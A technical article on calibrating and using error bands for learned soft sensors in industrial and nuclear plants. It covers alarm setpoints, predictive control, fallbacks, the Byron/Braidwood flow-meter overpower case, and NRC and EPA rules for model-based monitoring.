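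After the supplier's move, training on the last 100 batches worked about as well as training on all past data. Under gradual drift, the 100-batch window was erratic, and with infrequent retraining it sometimes produced more bad predictions than no retraining. Even when overall coverage was on target, coverage was too low for batches near the upper control limit. Grouping batches by their true values partly explains this shortfall, but the model's errors were also larger near the limit, so part of it is probably real.

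Some plants can't retrain freely because changing a validated model would invalidate its certification. Zong and colleagues leave the model frozen and add a bounded correction to its output. A language model assesses which of five kinds of error is likely, such as a fixed offset or a change in scale, from shift logs and maintenance records. Laboratory results refine that assessment as they arrive, and the correction shrinks when the evidence is weak or contradictory. In tests on a mineral thickener and a simulated penicillin fermentation, the correction reduced the average error by more than 20% under major shifts. The old calibration errors don't apply to the corrected estimate, so the band needs recalibrating, just as it does after retraining.

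Updating is harder if the old data are unavailable. A network trained further on new data alone tends to lose accuracy on the old conditions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Wiltschko, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and assessment of the uncertainty-aware data-informed continual machine learning approach*, address this for critical heat flux, where institutions often keep their measurements confidential. Their method, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, passes on a model instead of the data:

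1. The first institution trains a network and shares it with the range of each input and a limit on acceptable uncertainty. The limit comes from the network's spread on its own data.
2. The second institution generates random inputs within those ranges and runs the network on them, with an ensemble, dropout or a similar method to estimate the spread.
3. It discards points whose spread exceeds the limit and draws new ones until it has as many as there were original measurements.
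4. It trains a new network on these synthetic points together with its own measurements.

The team tested this on the public tube database. In the stricter of two tests, the first institution had only the measurements taken at high coolant flow, and the second had only those taken at low flow. The table gives the mean percentage error on unseen data, with the standard deviation of the errors in brackets.

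| Network | High flow (old data) | Low flow (new data) |
|---|---|---|
| First institution's | 0.2% (13.7%) | −49.7% (156.1%) |
| Updated, filtered by ensemble | 3.1% (21.8%) | 6.4% (31.7%) |
| Updated, filtered by dropout | 1.9% (22.0%) | 5.5% (30.7%) |

The update made the network usable at low flow, but the scatter of its errors at high flow rose by more than half, so some forgetting remains. The published comparison does not include a network updated without synthetic points, so we cannot tell from it how much forgetting those points prevented. An earlier method, which shares the distribution of the old inputs, gave similar accuracy. The filtering therefore mainly helps institutions reveal less about their data, though Wiltschko and colleagues say it does not formally guarantee privacy.

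They use the spread only to judge whether a point resembles the network's training data, not as an error band. The synthetic points can't calibrate an error band either, because their "true" values are the first network's predictions and contain its errors. A band for the old conditions still requires the old measurements. The first institution could run the updated network on measurements that neither network has trained on and return only the required error quantile. This would calibrate the band without disclosing any data points.

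## Turning an interval into an alarm, a limit or a fallback

An error band helps a plant only when it changes what an operator or controller does. When the illustrative sensor reads 541 °C, someone has to decide whether to keep running or to cut power in case the coolant is already above 550 °C. The decision depends on how likely that is and how serious each mistake would be.

### The chance of exceeding the limit

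If the sensor's error is normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance that the true temperature is above the limit is

$$p = 1-\Phi\Big(\frac{550-541}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The ensemble's own spread is 3 °C, so the limit is three standard deviations away and $p$, the chance of an exceedance, is 0.13%. After conformal calibration, a 95% band has to extend 2.6 spreads instead of 1.96. Widening the spread in the same proportion, by about a third, gives 4.0 °C and raises $p$ to about 1.2%, almost nine times its original value.

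Suppose that cutting power for the next hour costs 1 unit, running while the coolant is too hot costs 200, and cutting power always prevents that loss. If $p$ is the probability that the coolant is too hot, continuing to run costs $200p$ on average, so cutting power is cheaper when $p$ is above 1/200, or 0.5%. The raw spread gives an average cost of 0.27 units for continuing, so the plant should keep running. Recalibrating the spread raises that cost to 2.4 units, so the plant should cut power instead.

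The reversal happens whenever a missed exceedance costs between 84 and 741 times as much as a power cut, so it doesn't depend on the exact figure of 200. Engineers who can't agree on the cost of an exceedance may still agree on where it lies relative to that range.

### The tail beyond a 95% band

The figure of 1.2% relies on the normal distribution. The conformal band supports a weaker claim, that about 5% of true values lie outside ±7.8 °C on average. It doesn't limit how far outside they lie, or on which side. An exceedance at 541 °C needs an error of more than 9 °C, and several error distributions with the same 95% band give very different chances of that:

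| Distribution of the errors | Chance of exceeding 550 °C |
|---|---|
| Uniform (no error above 8.2 °C) | 0% |
| Normal | 1.2% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 1.7% |
| All misses high and larger than 9 °C | 5% |

A developer can avoid assuming a shape for the error distribution by counting the calibration cases in which the true value was more than three spreads above the estimate. Adding one to the count and dividing by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, gives a slightly cautious estimate of the chance of such an error. With 199 cases, the result is 0.5% if there are no such errors and 1% if there is one. This calibration set is therefore too small to put the chance clearly below the cost threshold, and one unusual case can change the decision. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.5% takes 598 independent cases without such an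 error, about ten times the 59 needed for a 95/95 bound.

The operating regime matters as much as the shape of the tail. When the developer calibrated the two regimes separately, the band extended 2.2 spreads at full power and 3.9 at part load. With these bands, when the display reads 541 °C, the chance of an exceedance under the normal assumption is about 0.4% at full power and 6.6% at part load, so the plant should keep running in the first case and cut power in the second.

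### Setpoints for the illustrative sensor

An alarm usually has a fixed setpoint, which lies below the limit by the combined uncertainty of the channel. Suppose the electronics between the soft sensor and the alarm add an independent error of 3 °C. The conformal band then gives

$$550 - \sqrt{7.8^2+3^2} = 541.6\ \text{°C}$$

The electronics need their own term only if the calibration data did not pass through them. If the developer recorded the calibration errors at the alarm unit, the band already includes the 3 °C, and adding it again would waste margin.

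| Term for the soft sensor | Size | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's own 95% band | 5.9 °C | 543.4 °C |
| Conformal 95% band | 7.8 °C | 541.6 °C |
| One-sided 95/95 bound | 8.1 °C | 541.4 °C |
| Two-sided 95/95 band | 9.3 °C | 540.2 °C |
| Conformal band, multiplied by 1.96 again | 15.3 °C | 534.4 °C |

The last row uses the same extra factor as the neural-operator study by Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues. Used as a setpoint, a band this wide would trigger the alarm at any temperature above 534.4 °C, including the present 541 °C, even though it may look harmless or even prudent on a chart. The two-sided 95/95 band also triggers an alarm at 541 °C. The one-sided 95/95 bound, which is enough for a safety setpoint, leaves a margin of 0.4 °C.

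A fixed setpoint relies on the spread staying at 3 °C. In the unfamiliar condition where the ensemble's spread was 8.9 °C, the same formula gives a setpoint of 526.7 °C. An engineer can either base the fixed setpoint on the largest acceptable spread or have the alarm recalculate the allowance with every reading.

### Missed exceedances and needless alarms

The cost of a setpoint also depends on where the plant normally runs. Suppose the estimates vary around 538 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the sensor's errors are independent and normal with the recalibrated standard deviation of 4.0 °C. The coolant is then above 550 °C about 0.8% of the time. The last column of the next table uses the costs of 1 and 200 from the earlier calculation and assumes that operators cut power at every alarm. The table includes 539.7 °C because the chance of exceedance reaches 0.5% at that temperature,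 leaving out the electronics.

| Setpoint | Time in alarm | Exceedances missed | Alarm time with coolant below the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0% | 100% | – | 1.60 |
| 543.4 °C (raw band) | 4% | 57% | 90% | 0.96 |
| 541.6 °C (conformal band) | 12% | 29% | 95% | 0.58 |
| 539.7 °C (cost threshold) | 28% | 10% | 97% | 0.43 |
| 534.4 °C (1.96 applied twice) | 88% | under 0.1% | 99% | 0.89 |

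A band that is too wide is almost as bad as one that is too narrow. It misses practically nothing, but it would keep the plant at reduced power most of the time.

Even at the setpoint with the lowest average cost, 97% of the alarm time is needless. That is worth tolerating only while operators act on the alarms. If they lose trust in the alarms and respond to only half, the average cost at 539.7 °C rises from 0.43 to 1.02, which is higher than at the raw setpoint when operators respond to every alarm. An alarm that is active for more than a quarter of the year indicates that the plant runs too hot. Lowering the usual temperature by 3 °C would cut the time in alarm to about 6%.

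### Showing the uncertainty to operators

The mildest use of an interval is an advisory display, which leaves the decision to the operator. Purdue University has built one for its research reactor, PUR-1, as part of a digital twin (a set of models that run alongside the reactor on live data). *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve requirements for the twin. One is to quantify uncertainty, because operators' trust depends on seeing how certain an output is and what it is based on. The display shows the predicted consequences of an action, recommends what to do, and lets the operator switch between models of different accuracy.

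The requirement is plausible, but the paper presents it as a design principle and doesn't test it on operators. A test would give crews the same simulated faults with and without the band and compare how many exceedances they miss, how often they cut power needlessly and how long they take. Asking crews whether they trust the display would not be enough, since they can trust a band that is too narrow.

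The display format needs testing too, because two correct displays of the same estimate can suggest opposite actions. A 95% band from 533 to 549 °C lies wholly below the limit and looks safe, but a display reading "Chance of exceeding the limit: 1.2%; cut power above 0.5%" indicates that power should be cut. If the plant's rule is to act at 0.5%, the display should show the upper bound that the temperature has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Under the normal assumption, that bound is 551.3 °C, which is over the limit.

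### When to ask for a sample

If a laboratory can measure the quantity, an operator can respond to a wide interval by asking for a sample. The sample is worth taking only if some plausible result would change the decision.

Take the diesel soft sensor, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.6 ppm, and suppose the sulphur limit is 10 ppm and the estimate is 9.2 ppm. The chance that the product is over the limit is 9%. The laboratory's own error has a standard deviation of 0.8 ppm. If the two errors are independent, weighting each value by the inverse of its variance reduces the combined standard deviation to

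$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/0.6^2+1/0.8^2}} = 0.48\ \text{ppm}$$

If the assay also gives 9.2 ppm, the chance falls to just under 5%. A refinery that accepts a 5% risk would hold the batch before the assay and release it afterwards, while one that accepts only 1% would still hold it. A single confirming sample also cannot reveal a constant laboratory error.

The result may take hours to arrive. Until then, the operator has to act on the current band, for example by sending the product to a separate tank.

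### Tighter constraints in predictive control

Model predictive control forecasts how the plant would respond to several possible actions, applies the first step of the best plan, and then repeats the process. Engineers can build uncertainty into it by requiring the upper bound, instead of the estimate, to stay below the limit at each step $j$ of the forecast:

$$\hat T_{t+j} + q_j\,u_{t+j} \le 550$$

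Here $u$ is the predicted spread and $q_j$ the calibrated multiplier for forecasts made $j$ steps ahead. If the one-sided multiplier is 2.2 and the spread is 3 °C, the controller may plan for estimates up to 543.4 °C. If the spread grows to 5 °C ten minutes ahead, the ceiling then falls to 539 °C. The developer has to calibrate each $q_j$ on errors from forecasts made $j$ steps ahead, because errors in the present estimate are usually smaller.

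A controller that searches for the best predicted result tends to choose actions whose results the model has predicted too favourably. Suppose ten actions would all lead to the same true temperature, and the forecasts have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The lowest forecast is then on average 4.6 °C too low. A band calibrated on ordinary operation doesn't allow for this selection, so the calibration set should include actions that the controller chose.

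### The 2026 test at Purdue

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports a live test of automatic control on PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated the movements of an auxiliary rod, and a cloud service in Virginia linked them to the digital twin. The team first used a digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation). The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at the site moving a control rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the automatic control throughout the test.

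The test therefore used a learned model, but the announcement doesn't mention error bands. The August paper by Theos and colleagues describes the twin in more detail. A Gaussian process uses the heights of the control rods to estimate the multiplication factor, which measures how well the core sustains the chain reaction. The predicted uncertainty indicates how far to trust the estimate and helps users choose between models. The paper doesn't describe any case in which large uncertainty changed a control command.

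The twin's predictive controller constrains reactor power, how fast power may change and the reactivity the rod may add, but the paper doesn't describe tightening these constraints to allow for errors in the estimates. In slides from March 2026 on a related project at the same reactor, Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue group, describes a scheme for choosing actions. It forecasts the result of each possible action, rules out those that would break a safety constraint and scores the rest. The slides don't mention uncertainty. If the scheme checks only the central forecast, it would allow an action with a forecast just below the limit, however wide the uncertainty band.

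The twin's errors are large enough for a margin to matter. Over two cycles of raising and lowering the power, its predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. If those errors were normal with zero mean, a one-sided 95% margin would be about 19%. Predictions from a second surrogate, for the neutron flux throughout the core, differed by 3.6% from the simulations that supplied its training data, but by 17.8% from measurements with irradiated gold foils. A band calibrated on the simulations would have been several times too narrow for the reactor.

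PUR-1's architecture protected the reactor. Data leave its control system through a one-way link, and the twin can send commands only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig's rod contains indium foils and makes small changes to the chain reaction, while the licensed safety system monitors the reactor independently. A wrong estimate could therefore disturb the experiment without disabling the protection. The test is good evidence for this layout and for real-time remote control, but it doesn't show that a controller can safely use a learned error band.

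### Falling back

A plant also needs a rule for when to stop using the estimate. The trigger can be an interval too wide to be useful, inputs unlike the training data, or a lost signal.

The PUR-1 twin handles lost signals with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement according to their uncertainties. When data packets fail to arrive, the controller can use the filter's prediction in place of the measurement. This works for short gaps, but the uncertainty grows with every step without a measurement.

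An engineer can turn that growth into a time limit. Suppose the illustrative sensor reads 535 °C when its flow signal fails. The recalibrated variance is 15.8 °C², and each minute without the signal adds 1 °C². The chance of exceeding 550 °C passes 0.5% after 18 minutes, and by then the plant should have switched to another source or reduced power. If the sensor reads 541 °C when the signal fails, the chance is above 0.5% from the start, so the plant should switch or reduce power immediately.

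The same filter can detect bad measurements. It squares the difference between measurement and prediction, divides by the expected variance and raises an alarm if the result is too large. Theos and colleagues give a threshold of 3.84 as an example, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate. Because the twin updates once a second, this threshold would produce about 4,300 false alarms a day in a healthy reactor. To deal with this, they allow the threshold to be raised and count alarms over time. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of about 19 would cut the number to one a day.

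The plant can fall back on a conservative value or a hardware channel. In the unfamiliar condition with a spread of 8.9 °C, the soft sensor's upper bound is 564 °C. A simple heat balance that assumes the lowest permitted flow is cruder, but it might give a more useful maximum of 547 °C. An engineer may use the lower of the two bounds only if the heat balance is a true worst case. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the lower one can have up to a 10% chance of being too low.

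A hardware channel is a useful fallback only if it doesn't share the soft sensor's fault. If the flow meter has drifted, a backup calculation that uses the same meter will repeat the error. The plant should also wait until the interval has stayed narrow for some time before returning to the soft sensor, or it may switch back and forth every few minutes.

### Higher licensed power from a smaller uncertainty

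Reactor operators have been earning extra output from narrower error bands for more than 20 years, though with better instruments rather than learned models. No instrument reads a power reactor's total heat output directly. Operators calculate it from the feedwater, the water that enters the steam generators (or the reactor itself in a boiling-water plant):

$$Q \approx \dot m\,(h_{\text{steam}} - h_{\text{feedwater}})$$

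where $\dot m$ is the feedwater flow and $h$ the heat content per kilogram. If the flow reading is 1% low, the calculated power is also 1% low, and operators who hold the display at 100% will run the reactor at about 101%.

US accident analyses traditionally assumed that a plant was running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring reactor power. A rule change in June 2000 let plants with more accurate measurements assume a smaller margin and apply for a higher power limit. If the uncertainty falls from 2% to 0.4%, the plant can raise its power by 1.6% without changing the power level assumed in its accident analysis. The NRC calls this a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate and puts the gain at less than 2%.

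The gain is small in percentage terms but valuable. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the NRC raised the thermal power limit for each of two reactors from 3,951 to 4,016 MW. At Catawba 1 in South Carolina, more precise flow measurement added 20 MW of electrical capacity, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Approves Measurement-Related Uprate at Duke Energy’s Catawba Reactor*.

### Overpower at Byron and Braidwood

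The risk is that the instrument is less accurate than its stated uncertainty. In 1999, the Illinois plants Byron and Braidwood, with two reactors each, installed Crossflow ultrasonic flow meters to correct their venturis, which infer flow from the pressure drop at a narrowing in the pipe. Deposits tend to make a venturi read high, so the plant produces less power than its display shows. According to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*, the purpose was to recover this lost output within the existing licence, and nobody had asked the agency to approve the meters as the basis for an uprate there.

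The ultrasonic readings turned out to be too low. On Byron 1, engineers compared a measurement on the main feedwater pipe with the meters on its four branches and found that they disagreed. NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* records the first estimates of how far the reactors may have exceeded their limit of 3,586.6 MW:

| Reactor | Possible excess | In megawatts of heat |
|---|---|---|
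| Byron 1 | about 1.5% | 54 |
| Byron 2 | about 0.6% | 22 |
| Braidwood 2 | up to 0.8% | 29 |

The NRC had accepted in 2000 that the Crossflow design could achieve an uncertainty of 0.5% or better, depending on the installation. The excess at Byron 1 was three times that. On Byron 2, only one of the four meters showed abnormal signals. If each branch carries a quarter of the flow and the other three meters were right, the abnormal meter read about 2.4% low.

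*Supplement One to Licensee Event Report (LER) 454-2003-003-00* (2004), from Exelon, which ran the plants, attributes the errors to "signal noise contamination". This noise shifted the readings in one direction, so averaging more of them would not have reduced the error the way it usually does with noise.

The company had a chance to catch the problem earlier, in October 2002, when it investigated why its units differed but could not find the cause. According to Exelon slides that the NRC released, the station nevertheless concluded that the meters were within their expected tolerance and that Byron was within its licensed power, though it acknowledged that the evaluator disagreed. One supporting argument was that fuel burnup matched predictions to within its uncertainty. That is weak support, because a check with an uncertainty above 1.5% can't rule out a 1.5% excess. The case is one example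 of how people may treat a discrepancy as covered by a stated uncertainty. A better rule is to investigate any lasting difference in one direction, even a small one.

When the error was discovered in August 2003, the plants had a good fallback. Operators at Byron went back to the uncorrected venturi readings and reduced power to match. At Braidwood 2, they removed the correction for the two branches with noisy signals. Braidwood 1 passed its tests at first, but the company later took that unit's meters out of service too.

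The problem extended beyond these two sites. The NRC counted 30 reactors with Crossflow meters, 13 of which had used them to justify an uprate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Fort Calhoun in Nebraska gave up an increase from 1,500 to 1,524 MW before putting it into effect. By June 2007, NRC staff had listed overpower at six plants in an internal note, *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), and acknowledged that the reviews in 2000 had not dealt adequately with hydraulic effects. In September, the NRC (2007) suspended its approval of the meter. Some plants had run about 2.5% above their licensed power, more than the traditional 2% allowance. The NRC said that they had operated safely and without affecting public health, but that the manufacturer had not shown that the meter could consistently achieve its stated accuracy.

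Byron and Braidwood eventually got uprates of about 1.6%, which NS Energy attributes to improved monitoring of feedwater flow. This time the NRC reviewed how the plants would deal with reported deficiencies in the instruments and what guidance operators would follow to keep the reactors below their limits.

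## What regulators have accepted and what they now ask for

The NRC approved the Crossflow meter based on a stated accuracy that the meter did not always achieve in service. A plant that wants credit for a learned estimator faces the same kind of review, made harder because the estimate rests on past data instead of a physical measuring principle. Regulators have some precedents. US nuclear plants have sought permission since the 1990s to check their instruments against model estimates, and US industrial sites can already replace an emission analyser with a model that passes accuracy tests.

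### Checking instruments against an estimate

Nuclear plants traditionally calibrate their instruments at every refuelling outage. Technicians isolate each instrument from the process, sometimes remove it, and apply a series of known inputs, as PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* describes. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, a 2006 review of the alternatives by the University of Tennessee for the NRC, puts the cost at $900 to $2,000 per calibration and reports that fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 channels calibrated needed any maintenance. Calibrating a working instrument can also introduce a fault, and it exposes staff to radiation.

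On-line monitoring compares each instrument's reading with an estimate of what it should be, so that technicians need to calibrate only the instruments whose readings differ from the estimate. The data come from the running plant, but analysts can process them weeks later. Some methods make the estimate by averaging the readings of several instruments that measure the same quantity. Others learn how the readings of different instruments normally vary together. The best known of these is the multivariate state estimation technique (MSET), which Argonne National Laboratory developed.

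MSET stores a selection of past plant states, each a list of readings from a period when the instruments were healthy. It compares the current readings with every stored state and builds the estimate from the most similar ones:

$$\hat x = A\,(A^\top \otimes A)^{-1}(A^\top \otimes x)$$

Each column of $A$ is a stored state, and $x$ is the list of current readings. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for a similarity function, so $A^\top \otimes x$ lists how similar the current readings are to each stored state. The inverse matrix corrects for stored states that resemble one another. It doesn't depend on $x$, so a computer can calculate it in advance. The NRC review classifies MSET as a form of kernel regression. With a Gaussian similarity function, the formula is the same as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with zero prior mean and zero noise variance.

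An instrument's estimate depends partly on its own reading, so when the instrument drifts, its estimate drifts in the same direction. Suppose a model of two flow meters has three stored states, in which both meters read 90, 100 or 110. The true flow is 100, but one meter has drifted to 104. Plain kernel regression, which averages the stored states weighted by similarity, estimates 101.7 for both meters if the Gaussian kernel has a width of 10. The faulty meter then appears only 2.3 too high, and the healthy one appears 1.7 too low. Engineers call this effect "spillover". It is smaller in models with more instruments, and typical models use up to about 30 closely correlated signals.

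### From the estimate's uncertainty to a drift limit

The review splits the expected squared error into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat x)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Here $y$ is the measured value and $\sigma^2$ is the measurement noise. The variance of the estimate measures how much it would change with different training data. Analysts can calculate this variance from a formula for kernel regression, or by bootstrapping with 50 to 200 resamples. MSET suits bootstrapping because it trains quickly.

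The bias is harder to estimate because that requires the true value, which is unknown. Argonne's method removes noise from the recorded signal with wavelets (short wave-like functions that separate fast fluctuations from slow ones) and treats the result as the true value. It then adds random noise back many times to see how the estimates vary. But slow instrument drift during the training period looks like part of the smooth signal, so the method would treat it as part of the true value. The review lists error-free training data among the assumptions that still needed checking, and says that determining the uncertainty is much more complicated than the industry's proposal had allowed for.

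The uncertainty reduces how far an instrument may drift before the plant must act. The review subtracts it from the allowance that the setpoint calculation already contains. If the terms are independent, the limit beyond which the plant must declare the instrument inoperable is

$$\text{limit} = \sqrt{D^2 + T^2 + C^2 - U^2 - P^2}$$

where $D$ is the allowance for drift, $T$ the accuracy of the test equipment and $C$ the calibration accuracy. $U$ is the uncertainty of the model's estimate, and $P$ is a penalty for watching the instrument at only one operating point. A plant that checks its data every three months in an 18-month cycle may use only 15/18 of the drift allowance, because the instrument can drift further before the next check.

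This formula gives a less conservative limit than it appears to. Suppose the first three terms combine to 1.0% of the instrument's range, $U$ is 0.5% and $P$ is zero. The limit is then 0.87%. If $U$ is the half-width of a normal 95% band and nothing else is known about the drift, an instrument that differs from its estimate by 0.87% has about a 30% chance of having drifted by more than 1.0%. To be 95% sure that the drift is no more than 1.0%, the plant would have to act when the difference reaches 0.58%. The review also describes a lower limit, at which the plant schedules a calibration, and suggests using judgement to set it slightly below the upper one. In this example, a limit only slightly below 0.87% would still be too high to give 95% confidence.

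A narrower uncertainty band can also delay the need for calibration. In the review's example of an instrument that drifts slowly over six years, calibration is due almost a year earlier with the larger of two uncertainties than with the smaller.

### The fourteen conditions of 2000

In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, asked the NRC to accept on-line monitoring as a reason to calibrate instruments less often. Plants would calibrate at least one instrument from each redundant group every fuel cycle, plus any that the monitoring flagged. In a group of four with a two-year cycle, each instrument would go up to eight years between calibrations, the maximum EPRI proposed.

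NRC staff objected that monitoring doesn't test an instrument over its full range, including the setpoint at which it must trip the reactor. They also pointed out that the estimates are less accurate than the references technicians use, that nobody can trace the estimates' accuracy to a national standard, and that technicians would inspect the instruments less often. EPRI replied that more frequent checks would outweigh the lower accuracy, and that calibrating one instrument every year or two would maintain traceability to the standard.

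The NRC accepted the concept in July 2000. It endorsed no particular algorithm, and instead set 14 conditions that any plant would have to meet in its own application for a licence change:

| Condition | What the plant has to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has bounded every uncertainty in the estimate and allowed for it in the limits or setpoints, and the method's weaknesses have an insignificant effect on safety |
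| 2 | It leaves out instruments that always read near one end of their range, unless it can justify including them |
| 3 | The algorithm can tell a real change in the process from instrument drift |
| 4 | It has a penalty for monitoring at a single operating point |
| 5, 9 | The drift limits agree with the setpoint calculations and the safety analysis |
| 6, 7 | An accepted deviation gives 95/95 confidence that the drift is within the value in the setpoint calculation |
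| 8 | The technical specifications list the deviation that makes an instrument inoperable |
| 10, 11 | Defence in depth remains, and the monitoring equipment is isolated from the safety instruments |
| 12, 13 | Software, calculations and equipment meet nuclear quality rules |
| 14 | The system passes a full test with signals of known accuracy before its first use and before every scheduled check |

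Conditions 1, 3 and 6 would be reasonable demands on any soft sensor. They require a result but not a particular method, so a plant could meet them with a bootstrap, a Gaussian process or a conformal bound. The conditions do not specify what evidence would be enough, for example how many independent cases the 95/95 claim needs or how similar those cases must be to future operation.

The approval had little effect. In a project summary for the US Department of Energy, Shumaker reports that the industry found a few of the conditions too restrictive and costly, and so had not used monitoring to reduce calibrations. Some plants still ran the software. At Palo Verde in Arizona, an MSET system detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed pump seal, although it had no role in the plant's licence. In France, the utility EDF introduced monitoring based on a form of averaging at all its nuclear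 stations, with its regulator's permission.

### The method that the NRC approved in 2021

The first monitoring method included in US licences also relies on averaging. The company Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) submitted it in 2020 for pressure, level and flow transmitters. Its software averages the readings of transmitters that measure the same quantity and flags any that differ too much from the average. If one of four transmitters drifts by 1%, the average moves by 0.25%, so that transmitter appears to have drifted by only 0.75%.

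The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* relies mainly on operating records. The most direct evidence comes from Sizewell B in England, where staff monitored transmitters and calibrated them manually in parallel. The results matched in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, monitoring flagged a transmitter that did not need adjustment, which creates unnecessary work but is safe. In about 0.5%, monitoring missed a transmitter that did need adjustment.

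That last figure is a share of all calibrations, and a better measure would be the share of bad transmitters that monitoring missed. According to the evaluation, about 10% of transmitters need adjustment after a fuel cycle. If the same was true at Sizewell, monitoring missed about one bad transmitter in 20.

Averaging can't reveal a drift that all the transmitters share. AMS found no such case in records covering hundreds of transmitters, but one occurred at Millstone 3 in Connecticut in 1987, when oil leaked slowly from a group of identical pressure transmitters and they all drifted the same way. The approved method therefore includes a "backstop", a maximum period after which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group. Five action items replace the earlier list of 14 conditions, and one of them requires applicants to explain how they will use the backstop. Applicants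 must also attribute any error to the transmitter until tests show that another component caused it.

The NRC's final evaluation is dated 11 August 2021. According to AMS, Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia were the first to use it. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2022) describes Vogtle's proposal to replace fixed calibration dates in the technical specifications with calibration based on the transmitters' condition. On another undated page, AMS says six reactors have approval and 11 more have applications under review.

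This is a precedent for letting an estimate replace a routine measurement check, but the estimate is an average rather than the output of a learned model. The evaluation applies only to these transmitters, and every other kind of sensor requires a separate review.

### A learned method under discussion

Owners of pressurised-water reactors are now preparing an application for a learned method. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) compares "advanced pattern recognition" with several kinds of average on four water-level transmitters from one steam generator, three narrow-range and one wide-range. The models were trained on data from a healthy period, and the test data come from a period when one narrow-range transmitter drifted.

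The learned model's estimates stayed accurate for all four transmitters, including the faulty one. The simple average failed badly because the faulty transmitter drifted towards it and so appeared to agree with it better than before. The example shows a weakness of averaging instruments that normally differ by a constant amount, but a simple average is a weak baseline. Westinghouse also tested averages that correct for each transmitter's usual offset or leave out the one under test, but those comparisons are withheld from the public version. The published example covers a single fault and gives no error band for the learned estimates.

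The NRC has made no decision on the method. Fields (2025) reports in *Summary of the April 29, 2025, Closed Pre-Application Meeting* that NRC staff saw a demonstration and that the agency made no commitments. An NRC notice (2026) lists another closed meeting, on 22 September 2026, about the results of a "readiness review", which suggests that the owners' group was still preparing its application.

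### Models in place of emission analysers

Environmental regulation offers the clearest example of a numerical test for a soft sensor. US plants that must monitor pollutants such as nitrogen oxides normally install an analyser in the stack. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 Performance Specification 16, a plant may instead use a predictive emission monitoring system where the applicable rule allows it. This system uses a model to estimate the pollutant's concentration from readings such as fuel flow, temperature and load. The model can be a physical formula or a neural network.

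A test team measures the stack gas with a reference method and compares the results with the model's estimates. It does this at low, medium and high levels of a key operating variable, normally with at least nine runs at each. The main measure is the relative accuracy, where a lower figure is better:

$$RA = \frac{|\bar d| + t\,s_d/\sqrt{n}}{\bar R}\times 100\%$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference between reference and model, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ the number of runs and $\bar R$ the mean reference value. The factor $t$ comes from the t-distribution at 95% confidence and is 2.306 for nine runs.

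| Concentration | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Above 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 10% or better |
| 10 to 100 ppm | Relative accuracy of 20% or better |
| Below 10 ppm | Mean difference of at most 2 ppm |

Suppose the reference average is 50 ppm and the model reads 3 ppm low on average, with a standard deviation of 4 ppm. The second term in the numerator is 2.306 × 4/3 = 3.1 ppm, so the relative accuracy is 12% and the model passes. If the model read low by more than 3.1 ppm on average, the operator would have to scale its estimates up.

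A model used to show continuous compliance must also have a correlation coefficient of at least 0.8 with the reference, and its estimates must not vary significantly more than the reference values. After certification, the plant checks the input sensors every day, compares the model with a portable analyser in most quarters and repeats the accuracy test every year. The comparison is stricter for large power stations under the acid-rain programme, which need 720 hours of data from a certified analyser.

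The test is a poor guide to the error of a single estimate, because the formula mainly limits the error of the average. A model with no bias and a standard deviation of 12 ppm would have a relative accuracy of 18% in nine runs at 50 ppm, which is enough to pass that part of the test. Yet a 95% band for one of its estimates would extend about 24 ppm each way, or almost half the reading. That may be acceptable for emissions, since many emission limits apply to averages over hours or days. A reactor limit applies at every moment, so it requires a bound on individual errors.

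Another advantage of the emission rules is that a technician can always check whether the model is still right by bringing an analyser to the stack. Nobody can check a model of a reactor core's hot channel this way.

### What nuclear regulators now say about uncertainty

Most of the recent nuclear texts on AI are advisory. In the US, the regulations and each plant's licence are binding. Regulatory guides describe methods that the NRC will accept, and an applicant may propose others. On its newer pages, the NRC writes "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies it used to call AI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026.

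In September 2024 the US, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators state that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" (quoted in Hansen's report for the news site MeriTalk), and conclude that it is therefore difficult to trust such a component to perform a function "with any level of integrity". They recommend continuous monitoring, modular designs that help to isolate faults, and clear documentation. The principles are not binding, and the regulators don't expect every country to adopt them.

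Taken literally, the regulators' statement is too strong for a fixed estimator in known conditions. By the same arithmetic as the 59-run rule, if a bound holds in 299 independent test cases from those conditions, we can be 95% confident that it fails there less than 1% of the time. The regulators are right about conditions that the test cases don't represent, such as a new fault or a transient outside the training data, because no number of ordinary cases can establish the failure probability there.

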